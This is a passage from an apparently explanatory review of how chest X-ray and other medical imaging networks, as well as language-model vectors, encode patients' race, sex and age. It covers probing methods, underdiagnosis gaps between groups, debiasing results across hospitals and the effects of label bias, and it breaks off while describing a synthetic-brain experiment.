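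This may be because race doesn't help predict disease, or because the ordinary disease network had already extracted whatever help there was. Glocker and colleagues argue against the second explanation by pointing out that the multitask network recognised race far better than the probe on the disease network did, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher. For sex the difference was about 0.07. The disease network therefore had not encoded race nearly as fully as it could have, but it may still have learned the small part that helps with diagnosis.

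They also examined the representations with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the disease network, the first component separated the ill from the healthy. Plots of the first four components showed no obvious grouping by race or sex, though younger patients clustered near the "no finding" end. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. This pattern suggests shared features rather than correlated tasks.

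However, the plots cover only four directions, while the head computes its score from all 1,024 numbers. In a sample of 1,000 patients from each group, the disease network's scores for pleural effusion had a different distribution for Black patients than for White or Asian patients (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). This does not establish that the network uses race, because the difference might come from differences in the patients' disease. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network uses race, but warn that their methods could miss weak dependence.

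### Gaps on matched test sets

Differences between patient groups also complicate the comparison of error rates. In CheXpert, Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than other patients and have fewer pleural effusions.

Glocker and colleagues therefore built new test sets by sampling patients with replacement from the original sets, so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates. They set one threshold for all patients, aiming for an overall false positive rate of 0.20. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an underdiagnosis, meaning that the program classifies an ill patient as healthy.

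| False positive rate | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

For "no finding", the gap vanished in one collection and shrank to 0.01 in the other. The team also tested networks trained on one hospital's patients on scans from the other hospital. The gaps stayed about the same, although Black patients' scans made up 7% of the training data in one collection and 18% in the other. In both experiments, the make-up of the test set seems to matter more than anything the network learned about race.

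Matching shows where a gap comes from, but the gap can remain in real hospitals, where patients are not matched. If a network tends to label young, ill patients as healthy, and a hospital's Black patients are younger than its other patients, the network will underdiagnose a larger share of them whether or not it responds to race.

For pleural effusion, matching narrowed the gap only slightly. On the matched CheXpert test set, the networks detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients. On the matched MIMIC-CXR set, they detected 80% and 85%. The networks also ranked Black patients less accurately on CheXpert, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.87 for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the gap there comes from a threshold that suits Black patients less well.

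The cause of these remaining gaps is unknown, but one candidate is label error. If doctors systematically misdiagnosed some groups, the test labels would contain the same errors, and resampling could not correct them.

### Overlearning in faces and text

Song and Shmatikov, whose sex classifier also encoded race, used the term "overlearning" for cases where a network trained for a simple task learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of it. In their experiments, a probe on a network that classified faces as male or female could identify which of about 500 people was in the picture 34% of the time, against 1.4% for always guessing the most common person. A probe on a network that predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews identified the right reviewer out of 137 in 33% of cases, against a baseline of 16%. Another network estimated patients' risk of death from medical records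 that did not include their ages, and a probe placed 33% of the patients in the right one of nine age bands, against a baseline of 16%.

The term "overlearning" implies that training caused the network to encode the attribute. Showing that a probe beats guessing the most common answer does not establish this, because a probe on an untrained network may also beat guessing, as it does in Glocker's table. The distinction hardly matters for Song and Shmatikov's purpose. They were concerned with apps that compute a network's first layers on a phone and send the resulting representation to a company's server, supposedly to keep the photograph or text private. An attacker who intercepts the representation can recover the attribute even if training did not put it there and the prediction head does not use it.

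In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) audited SteerViT, an image program that highlights the part of a picture matching a written prompt. It consists of a frozen general-purpose image network and added layers that process the prompt. Linear probes on the frozen network correctly identified gender in 90% of faces and race, which had seven categories, in 61%. Always guessing the most common category would give 53% for gender and 19% for race.

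With the added layers switched off, the program did not favour women or Black women. In grids of two men and two women, it highlighted a woman most about 55% of the time. In grids of four women of different races, it highlighted the Black woman most 22% of the time, close to an even share of 25%. With the layers switched on and the prompt "the man", that figure rose to 76%. The frozen network had the same weights in both conditions, so the bias arose in the added layers, and a probe on the frozen network could not have predicted it.

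An even share on average does not quite prove that the unprompted program ignored race and gender, because opposite effects in different pictures could cancel out. Even a network that encodes an attribute harmlessly in one product may be the basis for another product that is biased.

### Vectors from language models

Language models raise the same issue for text. They split their input into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. Companies often store such vectors for search or monitoring, sometimes with looser access controls than the original documents have.

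In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what can be inferred from such vectors. They gave hospital notes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and asked it to summarise the patient's stay. The input had no separate field for the patient's race. They trained probes to predict race from two vectors that a hospital might keep: the vector of the last token before the model starts writing, and the average of the vectors of all the input tokens. The 20,000 training notes and 2,500 test notes were divided equally among five racial categories, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

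The probes identified race in about 24% of cases from the last token's vector and about 32% from the average, both only modestly above chance. In a version of the model fine-tuned for the task, a linear probe recovered gender 77% of the time from the last token's vector and 99.7% of the time from the average. This would be expected if the notes refer to patients as "he" or "she", but it still means that the stored average is not anonymous.

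According to Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) showed that even when users have not disclosed their demographic traits, language models infer them from stereotypical cues in dialogue, encode them and use them in their replies. A probe alone could not establish that the models use these traits, because it tests only whether they are encoded.

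Shao and colleagues themselves studied answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where many users write a short description of themselves. They represented each answer as a vector x and its author's self-description as a vector h, and computed the matrix

Ω = (1/n) Σ x⁽ⁱ⁾ h⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ, summed over the n answers.

The singular values of Ω measure how strongly answers and self-descriptions vary together along successive pairs of directions. For Llama-3.1-8B and the mathematics site, the values declined gradually, whereas a single shared trait would have produced one large value and left the rest close to zero. Information about the author is apparently spread over many directions in the model's representation of the answer. Part of this information is probably subject matter, since somebody who mentions topology in their profile is likely to answer questions about topology.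 A model's representation of a user may therefore be hard to reduce to separate variables for race, gender and age.

### How powerful should a probe be?

The choice of probe affects all these results. A linear probe, such as the one Glocker and colleagues used, can only compute weighted sums of the representation. A nonlinear probe has at least one more layer and can detect combinations of values. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, which have the same sign for people in group A and opposite signs for people in group B. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, no weighted sum separates the groups, but a small two-layer network can separate them perfectly.

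The larger the probe, the less its success reflects the network under study, because a powerful enough probe learns to extract the attribute itself. If the "representation" were the raw pixels of a chest X-ray and the probe were a DenseNet, the AUC for race would exceed 0.95, but this would not show what any disease classifier encodes.

A large probe can also memorise its training examples. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) trained linear probes on three ImageNet networks to sort faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender. In the middle layers of two of the networks, the probes were very accurate on their training faces but did poorly on new ones. Krug and Stober conclude that the networks encode these groups, but not in a form a linear classifier can reliably separate.

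The accuracy on the training faces is weak evidence for that. One of the probed ResNet50 layers outputs about 100,000 numbers per image, and the probe had at most 14,500 training images. With more numbers than images, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including random ones. The accuracy on new faces is better evidence, because although it was low, it rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern.

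In a control task, the experimenter trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe fits these as well as the real labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity. Liu and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on control tasks for the point that results depend on the probe's capacity. Testing on new people already guards against memorisation, because one person's random label does not help to predict another's. It does not guard against a probe that itself learns to classify race, and the untrained network and the ImageNet network are better controls for that.

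In practice, a probe with more capacity does not always do better. On one of the averaged vectors, the two-layer probe used by Liu and colleagues identified race 27% of the time, while the linear probe reached about 32%. A two-layer network of that size can represent any weighted sum, so the information was available to it, but it trained less well. A probe's accuracy is therefore best read as a lower limit on how much can be recovered.

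How much capacity a probe should have depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The strongest available probe makes sense for studying privacy, since an attacker would use it. A probe meant to show what a prediction head could use should resemble that head. The head of a DenseNet-121 is linear, so a linear probe on the network's last representation is a fair match.

Probing results depend as much on the test data as on the probe. Azizi and colleagues found that linear probes on the frozen image network identified gender in 90% of pictures of a single face. When the probes had to classify the face in one corner of a four-face grid, accuracy with the same network fell to between 63% and 67% for gender, and from 61% to less than 30% for race. In medical data, results also depend on confounders such as age. A representation that encodes age reveals something about race in CheXpert, but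 might not at a hospital where the racial groups have similar ages.

### What a failed probe rules out

A negative probing result can rule out a head that gives one group generally higher disease scores. Suppose that no weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the last representation ranks Black patients above or below White patients better than chance. The head computes its disease score by taking one such weighted sum and converting it to a number between zero and one without changing the order. The score therefore cannot rank one group above the other better than chance either, whatever the head's weights are.

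The argument fails for earlier layers, because the nonlinear layers after them can use combinations that a linear probe misses. The argument also depends on the size of the test. Liu and colleagues retrained their language model with a penalty for making race predictable from the last token's vector, and the linear probe's accuracy on that vector dropped to 20.3%. The 95% confidence interval, 18.8% to 21.9%, includes chance but does not rule out a faint signal. The two-layer probe reached 20.6%.

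A model can still encode a protected attribute when a test of one of its vectors does not detect it. The average over the input tokens still revealed race about 32% of the time, much as before. A classifier trained on the text of the model's summaries also identified race in 30% of cases, although fewer than 1% of the summaries named a racial group. It did about as well on summaries written by hospital staff.

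## Comparing attribute encoding with gaps between groups

A probe on one network cannot show whether the prediction head uses what the probe recovers, so some researchers have compared networks. If networks use the race or age information they encode, those that encode it more strongly should also have larger gaps between groups.

### Who was wrongly called healthy

Researchers did much of this work to explain the results of *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and all three combined. They applied one threshold to all patients and counted how often each classifier returned "no finding" for a patient whose label listed a disease.

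In MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Women and young adults also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but it includes very few patients that old, and the NIH hospital admits only people whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

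Age gaps tend to be the largest. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small prediction heads on three frozen image networks and tested them on CheXpert. With two of the networks, the heads wrongly labeled ill patients as healthy 14 to 17 percentage points more often among patients under 40 than among those in the largest age group. The gap between Black and White patients was about 10 points. On chest CT scans, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* reports underdiagnosis rates of 0.63 to 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 40, about twice those of the comparison group.

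Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that such errors are not random. A classifier that was worse at reading some groups' X-rays would miss more disease in those groups and also wrongly call more of their healthy patients ill, but the groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer healthy patients wrongly called ill. However, the same pattern appears whenever one group's scores are generally lower than another's and both groups have the same threshold. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences in age and disease rates can shift both error rates this way even when the labels are right.

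### How an accurate classifier can produce the gap

Suppose that 10% of older patients' X-rays and 20% of younger patients' X-rays are truly clear. These rates are close to those in CheXpert, where Bernhardt and colleagues report "no finding" for 7% to 9% of women over 40 and 14% to 21% of women under 40, depending on race. Suppose also that clear X-rays look the same at every age, as do diseased ones, and that the evidence in the image follows a bell curve for each type and separates the two types with an AUC of 0.86.

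A network that cannot infer age requires the same evidence from everyone. If it wrongly clears 20% of ill older patients, it also wrongly clears 20% of ill younger ones. A network that can infer age makes better predictions by taking the group's prevalence p into account:

log-odds that the X-ray is clear = log(p / (1 − p)) + evidence in the image.

The first term is −2.2 for older patients and −1.4 for younger ones, so a younger patient needs less evidence to pass the same threshold. At a threshold where this network wrongly clears 20% of ill older patients, it wrongly clears 38% of ill younger ones. It also correctly clears 88% of healthy younger patients, compared with 74% of healthy older ones. These gaps occur even though the network's scores are correct probabilities in both groups and all the labels are correct.

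This network does use age, and one can still object to the result. If a program used the network to sort a waiting list, an ill 30-year-old would be nearly twice as likely as an ill 70-year-old to go to the back. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues hold that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because ill people in the group that is underdiagnosed more often lose out whatever the prevalence.

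A network that infers age imperfectly would fall between the two extremes. So wherever prevalence differs between groups, we should expect networks that encode the attribute more strongly to have larger gaps, even if the labels contain no prejudice.

### The correlation across networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for this relationship in 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 configurations and three random starts. The tasks were "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They also trained networks on CheXpert and on photographs of the retina and skin.

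A linear probe on each network's second-to-last layer measured encoding. Unfairness was the difference in underdiagnosis rates between two groups: White and Black patients, men and women, patients aged 18 to 40 and 80 to 100, or White men and Black women. The X-ray networks encoded all four attributes, and their gaps reached 30 points for age. The retinal networks missed eye disease at rates that differed by 43 points between age groups and by 3 points between the sexes. The gaps on skin images were below 2 points.

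The chest X-ray networks that encoded attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that encoding strength and gap size rise together in a straight line.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation of encoding with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
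| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

The correlations are strong, and every combination showed a positive correlation in networks trained on 14 labels at once. However, the p-values imply that each figure in the table comes from only about 25 to 35 networks, all trained on the same hospital's patients. The networks differed mainly in learning rate and weight decay, which affect everything a network learns. Settings that make a network fit the Boston data more closely could strengthen its encoding of age and widen its age gap without one causing the other. The article also warns that a network may not use what it encodes, which is in tension with its statement that the results "confirm" the use of demographic shortcuts.

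Yang and colleagues checked whether the make-up of the test set explained the gaps by balancing it for age, race and disease rate, much as Glocker's group had done in its probing study. Some gaps shrank, including the race gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained. This check does not rule out unbalanced training data as a cause, because balancing the test patients does not change what a network has already learned. The 18-point age gap in the example above would be just as large after balancing.

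### Debiasing at the original hospital

Four of the six training methods are designed to reduce reliance on the attribute. ReSample and GroupDRO give more weight to groups that are rare or on which the network performs poorly. DANN and CDANN penalise the network when a second network can predict the group from the first network's representation.

These methods worked well on new patients from the same hospital. With ordinary training, the rates at which networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and DANN closed that gap at a similar overall AUC.

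For "no finding", the networks with smaller gaps between groups in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration error, which is how far a network's scores are from the true rates. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. This may be because, as in the worked example, a network that ignores age cannot give correct probabilities to two age groups with different prevalence. The networks with smaller underdiagnosis gaps also had lower average precision, a measure of how many of the positive results are right.

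### What happened at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on X-rays from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. The networks that were most accurate in Boston were also the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness often did not transfer. For pleural effusion and age, the gaps in Boston and at the new hospitals had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

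This is partly because the gap at a new hospital equals the old gap plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changes. One network trained on CheXpert had practically no gap between the sexes for "no finding". In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Debiasing could not have prevented this, because it could only act on the original gap. The team chose a new threshold for each dataset, so an outdated threshold did not cause the gap.

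A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will later use the network, so the team compared eight rules for choosing a network from the home data alone. For each rule, they measured how much larger the resulting gaps were than those of the fairest network they could have chosen with hindsight. Choosing the network from which a probe recovered the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN, which suppresses the encoding, did best among the training methods.

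Differences between hospitals may account for this. "No finding" applies to 40% of the images in MIMIC-CXR but 10% of those in CheXpert, and the relation between age and disease probably differs as well. A network that encodes little about age is less likely to misapply a relation learned from the Boston images to other hospitals. The evidence is weaker for race than for age and sex because only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert, records race, so only eight of the 42 settings involve it. The rule also holds only on average, and a representation that does not encode the group is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, as Petersen and colleagues argue.

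### Audits of foundation models

Many newer diagnostic programs start from a foundation model, a network trained on a large and varied collection of data so that others can build on its representation. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India, and compared it with the DenseNet-121 from their probing study.

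They reduced each representation to its principal components and tested whether groups were distributed differently along the first three, which mainly separate ill patients from healthy ones. They compared men with women, and Asian, Black and White patients with one another. These four pairs, tested along three components, gave 12 comparisons for each model. Ten were significant for the foundation model and four for the DenseNet. Men and women differed significantly along all three components in the foundation model and along none in the DenseNet.

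The team then trained three prediction heads of increasing size on the foundation model and scored them by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Compared with each head's average over all groups, the score for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and the score for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The DenseNet's differences were smaller. The team had resampled the test set to match age, race and disease rates, so a different mix of patients is unlikely to have caused these gaps.

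The model with more group differences in its representation also had larger performance gaps, but the study compared only two models. The foundation model was less accurate for every group, and it could not be fine-tuned on CheXpert because its developers keep the weights private. A representation poorly suited to the data might both retain more variation unrelated to disease and lead to worse diagnoses for some groups. Glocker and colleagues say they could not identify the origin of the bias.

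Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports rather than from disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it compares the X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

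On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists but had larger gaps between groups than they did. The p-values for the larger gaps, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, are misleading. They apparently come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same images, so more resampling would shrink them further without adding any patients. If the test set resembles the rest of CheXpert, it includes fewer than 40 images of Black patients.

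The study also tested whether radiologists can recognise race, which Gichoya's work did not. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to judge sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. They judged sex fairly well, age much worse, and race only slightly better than chance. A linear probe on CheXzero's representation reached an AUC of 0.92 for women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients.

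Yang and colleagues suggest that this encoding might drive the underdiagnosis. When they compared CheXzero with a conventional DenseNet of nearly equal accuracy, CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps at other hospitals. These results do not clearly support any simple explanation of the gaps.

### Encoding without linear use

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding, use and gaps between groups separately on the same networks. They trained linear heads to detect ten findings from frozen representations of MIMIC-CXR images. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they used a linear formula to predict the representation from the characteristic and subtracted that prediction. They then retrained the heads and recorded how far the diagnostic AUC fell.

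| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the most strongly encoded characteristic, but removing it made almost no difference. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the hospital's records mattered more. It explained 51% of the variation in the falls, and the strength of encoding added less than 1%.

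The race gap did not follow the fall in AUC either. The AUCs of the best and worst of four racial groups differed by 0.069 on average. The network whose AUC fell least when race was removed had one of the larger gaps (0.083), while one of the two whose AUC fell most had the smallest gap (0.056). Removing race left the average gap almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071.

These results are evidence against the idea that strong encoding implies heavy use, but they do not contradict the correlations in Yang's 2024 study. Kim and colleagues removed only linear information, and a small nonlinear network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. They also measured gaps as differences in AUC. In the worked example, both networks have an AUC of 0.86 in both age groups, so this measure would miss the 18-point gap in underdiagnosis.

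Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis at a threshold before and after removing linear information about age, sex and race. On BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and text, the gap for patients under 40 fell from 17 points to 5. On RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays, it fell only from 14 to 10, and the gap between Black and White patients barely changed, from 11 to 10. Age information therefore seems to contribute to the age gap, at least in these heads. The race gap on RAD-DINO mostly comes from something else or depends on information the procedure didn't remove.

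The two networks also don't fit the correlation across models. RAD-DINO encoded age more strongly than BiomedCLIP (an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.78) but had the smaller age gap. Two networks are weak evidence, but Yang's correlations came from networks of the same design trained on the same images, so they may not hold for networks of different kinds. Which network ranks higher on encoding may even depend on the probe. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a linear probe could not recover race from some models, but a nonlinear one could.

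### What the comparisons controlled for

| Study | Controlled for | Possible remaining causes |
|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | Network design, random starts | Differences in age and prevalence, label errors |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Network design and training data; age, race and prevalence in one check | Training settings, prevalence in the training data, label errors |
| Glocker and colleagues | Age, race and prevalence in the test set; data for training the heads | Earlier training data, frozen weights, lower overall accuracy |
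| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Age, sex and race in the encoding test; radiologists' labels in some test sets | Age and prevalence in the diagnostic tests, image quality |
| Kim and colleagues | Patients; other illnesses, in part | Nonlinear use, label errors, image quality |
| Askari and Golnari | Patients and design of the heads | Prevalence, nonlinear use, label errors |

Label errors are especially hard to deal with because they affect both how the network is trained and how it is tested. Suppose doctors overlook disease in 20 of 100 ill patients from one group, and their reports become the labels. A network that repeats the doctors' mistakes will match every label and appear to have no gap, while one that correctly detects disease in all 100 will appear to make 20 errors. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that if we assume the training labels are biased, we can't trust test labels from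 the same source. They propose labeling the images again.

The labels in these collections also contain more ordinary errors, because software extracted most of them from radiologists' reports. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the software's labels matched radiologists' own with an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had examined whether such software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

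Differences in image quality can lead a model to encode an attribute and perform worse for one group without using the attribute in its predictions. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) describes a plausible case. Breast tissue absorbs part of the X-ray beam, which leaves the lungs behind it underexposed. A probe could recover sex from the underexposed area, and disease there would be harder to detect. The model would then miss more diagnoses in women, even if its prediction head gave no weight to sex.

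## Experiments that change the training

Yang and colleagues compared networks that already differed in how strongly they encoded age or race. Experimenters can instead change the encoding deliberately, or add a known bias to the training data, and measure the resulting gaps between groups.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly networks encoded a patient's age and checked whether fairness changed with it. They began with networks that detect pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-rays. The test has five steps:

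1. Attach a second head, which predicts age from the same representation that the disease head uses, and train both heads together.
2. Multiply the age head's effect on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes age easier to predict from the representation, a negative one makes it harder, and zero gives an ordinary disease classifier.
3. Train five networks for each of 25 factors. Then freeze each network and train a linear probe to predict age.
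4. Measure how steeply each network's true and false positive rates change with the patient's age. The team's measure, called separation, is the average steepness of two fitted logistic curves. A separation of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive result change by about 10% per decade of age.
5. Calculate the correlation between encoding and separation across the 125 networks.

A significant correlation indicates a shortcut. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly than usual, as an effect of the attribute that makes the network less fair without making it much more accurate. Some use of age may be legitimate, because the risk of many diseases rises with age.

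In the original data, patients with an effusion were on average three years older than those without. The team also discarded some patients to make a biased training set, with a difference of 11 years, and a balanced one, with similar ages. They ran the same test on CheXpert X-rays, with race as the attribute, and on photographs of skin. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with stronger encoding were less fair.

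| Task and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Biased | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | Balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Skin photographs | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Results for two further chest X-ray labels, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and "abnormal", were similar to those for effusion.

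The most informative comparison is between effusion networks that encoded age equally well. Among those whose probes missed the patient's age by 8.5 to 9.5 years, separation averaged 0.0016 after training on the balanced data (a change in the odds of less than 2% per decade of age) and 0.0384 after training on the biased data (47% per decade). How strongly a network encodes age is therefore a poor guide to how much it uses age, unless one also knows whether age helped predict effusion in the training data. This agrees with the earlier calculation about prevalence, in which knowing the patient's age does not improve the prediction if a disease is equally common at every age.

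With the biased data, suppressing the encoding of age roughly halved the separation and reduced accuracy only slightly. Balancing the data worked better and gave the same AUC as the original data (0.88). With the original data, suppressing age made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate, so it is debatable whether their use of age meets the team's definition of a shortcut.

The acne networks had a larger fairness gap by age than any of these, with a separation of 0.058 to 0.076, and were much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Patients with acne were 19 years younger on average than the others. Yet Brown and colleagues found no significant link between age encoding and fairness, and suggest other possible causes of the gap, such as acne looking different in some groups or labels varying in quality.

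However, the correlation for acne (0.18) is almost as large as the 0.22 for effusion in the original data, which the team counts as a shortcut. The p-values also depend on how many networks the team trained. As they acknowledge, the test can detect a shortcut but does not measure how much of the gap the shortcut causes.

### Why biased data reward a network for using the group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain the connection between the data and the use of an attribute with a standard rule of probability. For an image x, a disease label y and groups a,

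P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x), summed over the groups.

Training moves the network's score towards P(y | x) in the training data, which is the sum over groups a of P(y | x, a) P(a | x). Here P(y | x, a) is how often images like x have label y in group a, and P(a | x) is the probability that an image like x comes from group a. If similar images are equally likely to have the label in every group, P(a | x) does not affect the sum, and inferring the group does not lower the loss. But if the labels are biased against one group, a network that infers the group predicts the labels better.

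Suppose that half the patients belong to group B, and that the records list a random quarter of B's ill patients as healthy. If an image truly indicates disease with probability p, a network that can distinguish the groups learns to score it p for a patient in group A but 0.75p for one in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses ill patients in group B whose images have a p between 0.50 and 0.67. A network that cannot distinguish the groups learns a score of 0.875p for everyone, so it misses ill patients in both groups whose p is between 0.50 and 0.57. The second network also does harm, but comparing the groups' error rates would not reveal it.

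A skewed sample has the same effect even if every label is correct. If most of the ill patients in the data are women and most of the healthy ones are men, P(y | x, a) again differs between the groups.

### False labels in one group

Jones and colleagues measured "subgroup separability", the ease of telling groups apart, as the AUC of a network trained to predict the group. They tested 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, with AUCs from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. For each combination, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive training cases as negative. They then trained ten networks to predict disease from these labels and ten from the original ones, and tested them all against the original labels.

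Where separability was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

This fits the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below 0.9 are photographs of skin or the retina. Differences in disease or dataset size might explain part of the pattern. Separability also depends on the amount of data. The AUC of 0.64 for sex comes from the smallest dataset, whereas Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 with photographs from more than 280,000 patients.

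Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, removed this problem by using the same mammograms throughout. Their networks classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. They grouped the images either by the three manufacturers of the X-ray machines, which a network could identify perfectly, or into three random thirds, which it could not tell apart. In one group at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories.

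They then set a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 10% on a validation set, a separate set of images for tuning the network. They did this twice, once with correct labels and once with labels that had the same bias as the training data. The table shows the mislabelled group's true positive rate, measured against correct labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No false labels | False training labels, correct validation labels | False labels in both |
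|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GE | 8% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

When the false labels were in the Fujifilm images, the true positive rate fell for those images and barely changed for the other two manufacturers. When the false labels were in a random third of the images, all three thirds had nearly identical rates. With false validation labels, those rates were all about 0.83, so every group was worse off and there was no gap between groups to notice.

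The Hologic result depends mostly on the threshold. When the network flags a dense breast that is falsely labeled as not dense, the validation set counts it as a false positive, so the threshold must rise to keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%. The rate of 0.90 shows that the network could still detect most of the dense breasts, but a developer with only the biased labels would have chosen a threshold that missed half of them.

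Collecting more data from a mislabelled group may not improve fairness. Ceccon and colleagues found that false labels harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresentation did. Even when only a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were flipped, leaving that group out of the training data was better for fairness than including it.

False labels can also strengthen the encoding. Jones and colleagues trained probes on their disease networks and found that the networks trained on false labels encoded the group more strongly where it was easier to identify from the images. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship of this kind. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in networks that outline objects in images. Biased outlines for one group made the groups easier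 to separate in the network's representation.

### Synthetic brains with a planted bias

Real images may contain biases that nobody has recorded, so an experimenter can't be sure that a planted bias is the only one. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) therefore generated the images for *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*. They deformed a template of an average brain to make 2,002 three-dimensional MRI scans of imaginary people. A local deformation of the left insular cortex determined who was ill. A second local deformation marked the members of a group that included 70% of the ill people and 30% of the healthy ones.

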